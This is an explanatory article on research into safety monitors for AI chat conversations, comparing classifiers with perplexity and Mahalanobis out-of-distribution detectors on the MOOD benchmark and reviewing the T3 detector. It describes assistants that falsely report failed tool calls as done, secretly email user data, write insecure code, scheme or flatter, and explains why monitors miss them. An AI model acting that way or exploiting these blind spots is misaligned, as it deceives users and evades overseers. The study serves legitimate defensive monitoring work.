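Four of the seven test sets have unfamiliar prompts. One contains jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Two involve deception about software tools. In one example, a tool returns an error when the assistant tries to create a playlist, but the assistant tells the user the playlist is ready. In another, the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone before checking whether 17 is a prime number. In the fourth set, users ask for ordinary code and get code with security holes. The remaining three sets combine familiar prompts with strange answers, in which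 the assistant schemes in its written reasoning, flatters the user absurdly or steers them towards harmful behaviour.

"Out-of-distribution" here means outside the monitor's training data, though the pretraining data may well include all seven kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues argue that models mostly learn which behaviour is acceptable from later training, so leaving examples out of that stage is a reasonable way to simulate an unforeseen failure. For example, a pretrained model may predict flattering text very well, but the labelled conversations don't show whether a classifier should flag it.

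The team set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 ordinary safe conversations. They then measured recall, the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flagged. Flagging at random at the same rate would give a recall of 1%.

### Adding a score for unfamiliarity

For the perplexity detector, the team fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the classifier's activations at a conversation's last token lie from those of the safe training conversations. Feng and colleagues added these scores to the classifier's own:

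$$S=S_{\text{classifier}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}$$

λ was set to the largest value that did not lower recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, so the choice did not depend on the held-out misbehaviour. The ensemble's score was the highest score from its five classifiers.

These are the recalls, in percent, for monitors built from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Harmful conversations | Classifier | Ensemble of five | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
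|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
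| Published average | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The published averages include the familiar kind of misbehaviour, on which every monitor does well. Averaged over only the seven held-out kinds, the classifier alone catches 31.3% of misbehaviour, and adding both detectors raises this to 39.2%. The detectors therefore help slightly more than the published averages suggest, but even the best monitor misses most of the held-out misbehaviour.

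The monitors almost completely failed to detect insecure code and deception about tools. Many of these recalls are below 1%, so in those cases the monitor flagged harmful conversations less often than ordinary safe ones. The high recall on controlling answers may partly reflect their similarity to the training data. When the team had a language model search the classifier's training data for the held-out behaviours, it labelled 7.8% of the conversations it checked as containing controlling answers, the highest share for any behaviour. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to mistakes by the language model.

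The gain from Mahalanobis distance also depends on which activations the detector uses. With Gemma 2 9B, the best of six versions raised the published average by 6 points, while the other five raised it by only 0.5 to 1.8. The team picked the best version by its results on the test sets, so the 6-point gain is somewhat optimistic. The same version also gained 5 to 8 points with the three Qwen2.5 models, so the improvement is probably not just luck.

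### Why the monitors missed so much

The five classifiers in the ensemble gave highly correlated scores. All five were the same pretrained model with low-rank adapters, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such adapters preserve little of the disagreement between separately trained models. Taking the highest score helps only if at least one classifier rates the conversation as dangerous. It also raises some scores on safe conversations, which pushes the threshold up.

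Perplexity detected flattery well because many words in a flattering answer are surprising. A lie about a failed tool call may take only a few words in a long conversation, so those words barely change the average over all tokens.

For Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues examined the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B classifier. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and flattering and controlling answers lay near the same line. The team's explanation is that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions its training did not require.

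Conversations with insecure code or deception about tools lay farther from the line, and the detector brought the largest relative improvement on them. But recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The monitor can therefore still miss a conversation whose activations look unusual.

Adding the scores may contribute to this. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2. A conversation with a classifier score of −3 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 3, so the monitor flags it. A more unusual conversation, with a distance of 90, gets a total of 1 if the classifier confidently rates it safe, with a score of −8. Flagging a conversation when either score is high would catch the second conversation, but the two detectors would then have to share the 1% allowance for false alarms.

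### Larger models and more varied training data

Here are the published averages, in percent, for all six models:

| Model | Classifier | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 43.5 |

The classifier alone improved with size in both families. With the detectors added, the smallest Qwen model slightly outperformed a classifier about 20 times its size. But the detectors added almost nothing to Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model needed different training settings. The rule for choosing λ may also be responsible, because recall on every test set was nearly the same as the classifier's own, which is what a λ close to zero would produce.

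Developers could instead train the classifier on more kinds of misbehaviour and hope that it generalizes. To test this, the team trained six classifiers for each held-out kind, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They compared this with one classifier trained on all six kinds together. For Gemma 2 9B, the single classifier caught 82% of the scheming conversations, compared with 58% for the six separate ones, and 41% of the hidden tool use, compared with 24%. But it caught fewer of the jailbreaks, 61% compared with 69%, and still caught only 2% of the insecure code.

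Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with only some kinds of failure. Their comparison probably understates the benefit, because the single classifier was allowed to flag only 1% of safe conversations, while six classifiers that each flag 1% can together flag up to 6%.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A monitor that flags unfamiliar conversations can raise false alarms, because some of them are harmless. To measure this, the team translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%.

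When the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector, the false alarms fell to 7.6%. So few examples can have a large effect because the distance is scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose 40,000 training conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 80 units from the mean in that direction. Their squared distance is 6,400. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

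$$1+\frac{20}{40{,}000}\times 80^2=4.2$$

and the squared distance falls to 6,400/4.2, or about 1,520.

The average recall stayed at 44.8%, which supports the team's argument that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless. However, the wider variance would also make harmful conversations in Swahili look less unusual, and MOOD has no set of such conversations. Developers would also need examples of every other harmless but unfamiliar kind of conversation.

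A different detector had far fewer false alarms on Swahili. The team asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and added its uncertainty to the classifier's score. This raised the average recall from 38.8% to 41.2% and flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But with the smallest Qwen model, the same method lowered recall by one percentage point.

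*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that researchers should judge monitors by how well they discard incorrect predictions, not by how well they identify unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, the Swahili alarms are errors, even though they correctly identified the text as new.

### A million conversations

Harmful conversations may be very rare in practice. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations and 100 of them are harmful. At its published average recall of 45.7%, the best monitor catches about 46 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe conversations, or about 10,000. About one alarm in 220 is real. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes about 335 hours. The classifier alone would catch about 39 with the same number of false alarms.

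This assumes that every safe conversation is of a familiar kind. This monitor flagged 97.8% of the Swahili conversations. If 1% of the million conversations were harmless but just as unfamiliar, and it flagged them at the same rate, false alarms would nearly double to about 19,700.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also removes most of the advantage of adding the detectors. When the monitors flagged 0.5% of ordinary safe conversations, the average recall was 33.7% for the classifier alone and 35.5% with both detectors. In the example, that is about 34 and 36 real alarms, with 5,000 false ones in either case. If a monitor caught 46 harmful conversations, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 22,000 for half of its alarms to be real. MOOD's 2,160 safe conversations are too few to measure a rate that low.

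### Using only safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no harmful examples. Its detector, T3, flags any prompt that is too unlike a collection of about 40,000 safe ones. T3 represents each prompt with three different embedding models and uses four numbers to describe the prompt's surroundings in each model's embedding space.

For the first two numbers, the detector draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. It checks whether any of these balls contain the new prompt, and how many do. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. It measures the share of safe prompts inside this ball and checks whether there are any. T3 flags a prompt if its 12 numbers don't fit a model of the numbers that safe prompts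 usually produce.

Ganguly and colleagues tested two versions of this last model. These are the percentages of safe prompts that T3 wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the harmful ones, with the best competing method in each test:

| Benchmark | T3, both versions | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0 and 2.5 | 51.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2 and 20.8 | 14.1 (Perspective API) |
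| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8 and 17.3 | 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5 and 67.0 | 36.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 81.4 and 87.6 | 73.8 (Perspective API) |
| OR-Bench (harmful requests and safe ones that resemble them) | 22.2 and 25.2 | 14.8 (Llama Guard 3) |

T3 is excellent on some benchmarks and nearly useless on others. The paper reports a 37-fold reduction in false positives on OffensEval, but this compares T3 with a classifier whose false positive rate was 75.2%. The reduction is about 26-fold compared with Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. For OR-Bench, the team also trained T3 on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts.

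The best results depend heavily on the two numbers that compare a prompt with the others under test. Without them, false positives rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% in a separate experiment. This is a concern for real use, where a harmful prompt may be the only one among ordinary prompts. In a benchmark with hundreds of similar harmful prompts, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe prompts. A lone harmful prompt would have a larger ball that is more likely to contain safe prompts, which could make it look typical.

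Ganguly and colleagues also report nearly constant AUROCs across 14 languages, but all the prompts they tested as unfamiliar were harmful. A detector that flagged every prompt in Hindi or Japanese would have scored just as well on those languages. Similarly, a detector that flagged every programming request would have matched the AUROC above 0.995 they report on harmful programming requests. Neither test included a harmless counterpart like MOOD's Swahili set.

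T3's performance also depends on how well its developers choose the safe prompts. In one test, the team used the answers people preferred in a dataset of conversations as safe text and the answers they rejected as harmful text. The preferred answers contained a lot of profanity and were often nearly identical to the rejected ones. No method did significantly better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 as a first filter, then checking borderline cases with a model that can reason about intent.

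Mahalanobis distance did poorly in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench. It did much better when Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) applied it to the activations of chat models rather than to separate text embeddings. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, they report that it separated safe from unsafe inputs on Llama 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.913.

Chen and colleagues' method sorts safe inputs into clusters and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest cluster's centre, using only a small set of features from a sparse autoencoder. It scored 0.937, while a simple probe trained on labelled harmful examples scored 0.972 and also did better on the other five models. Labelled examples therefore help when developers have them, but this comparison doesn't show how the probe would do on a kind of harm missing from its training data, which is what MOOD tests.
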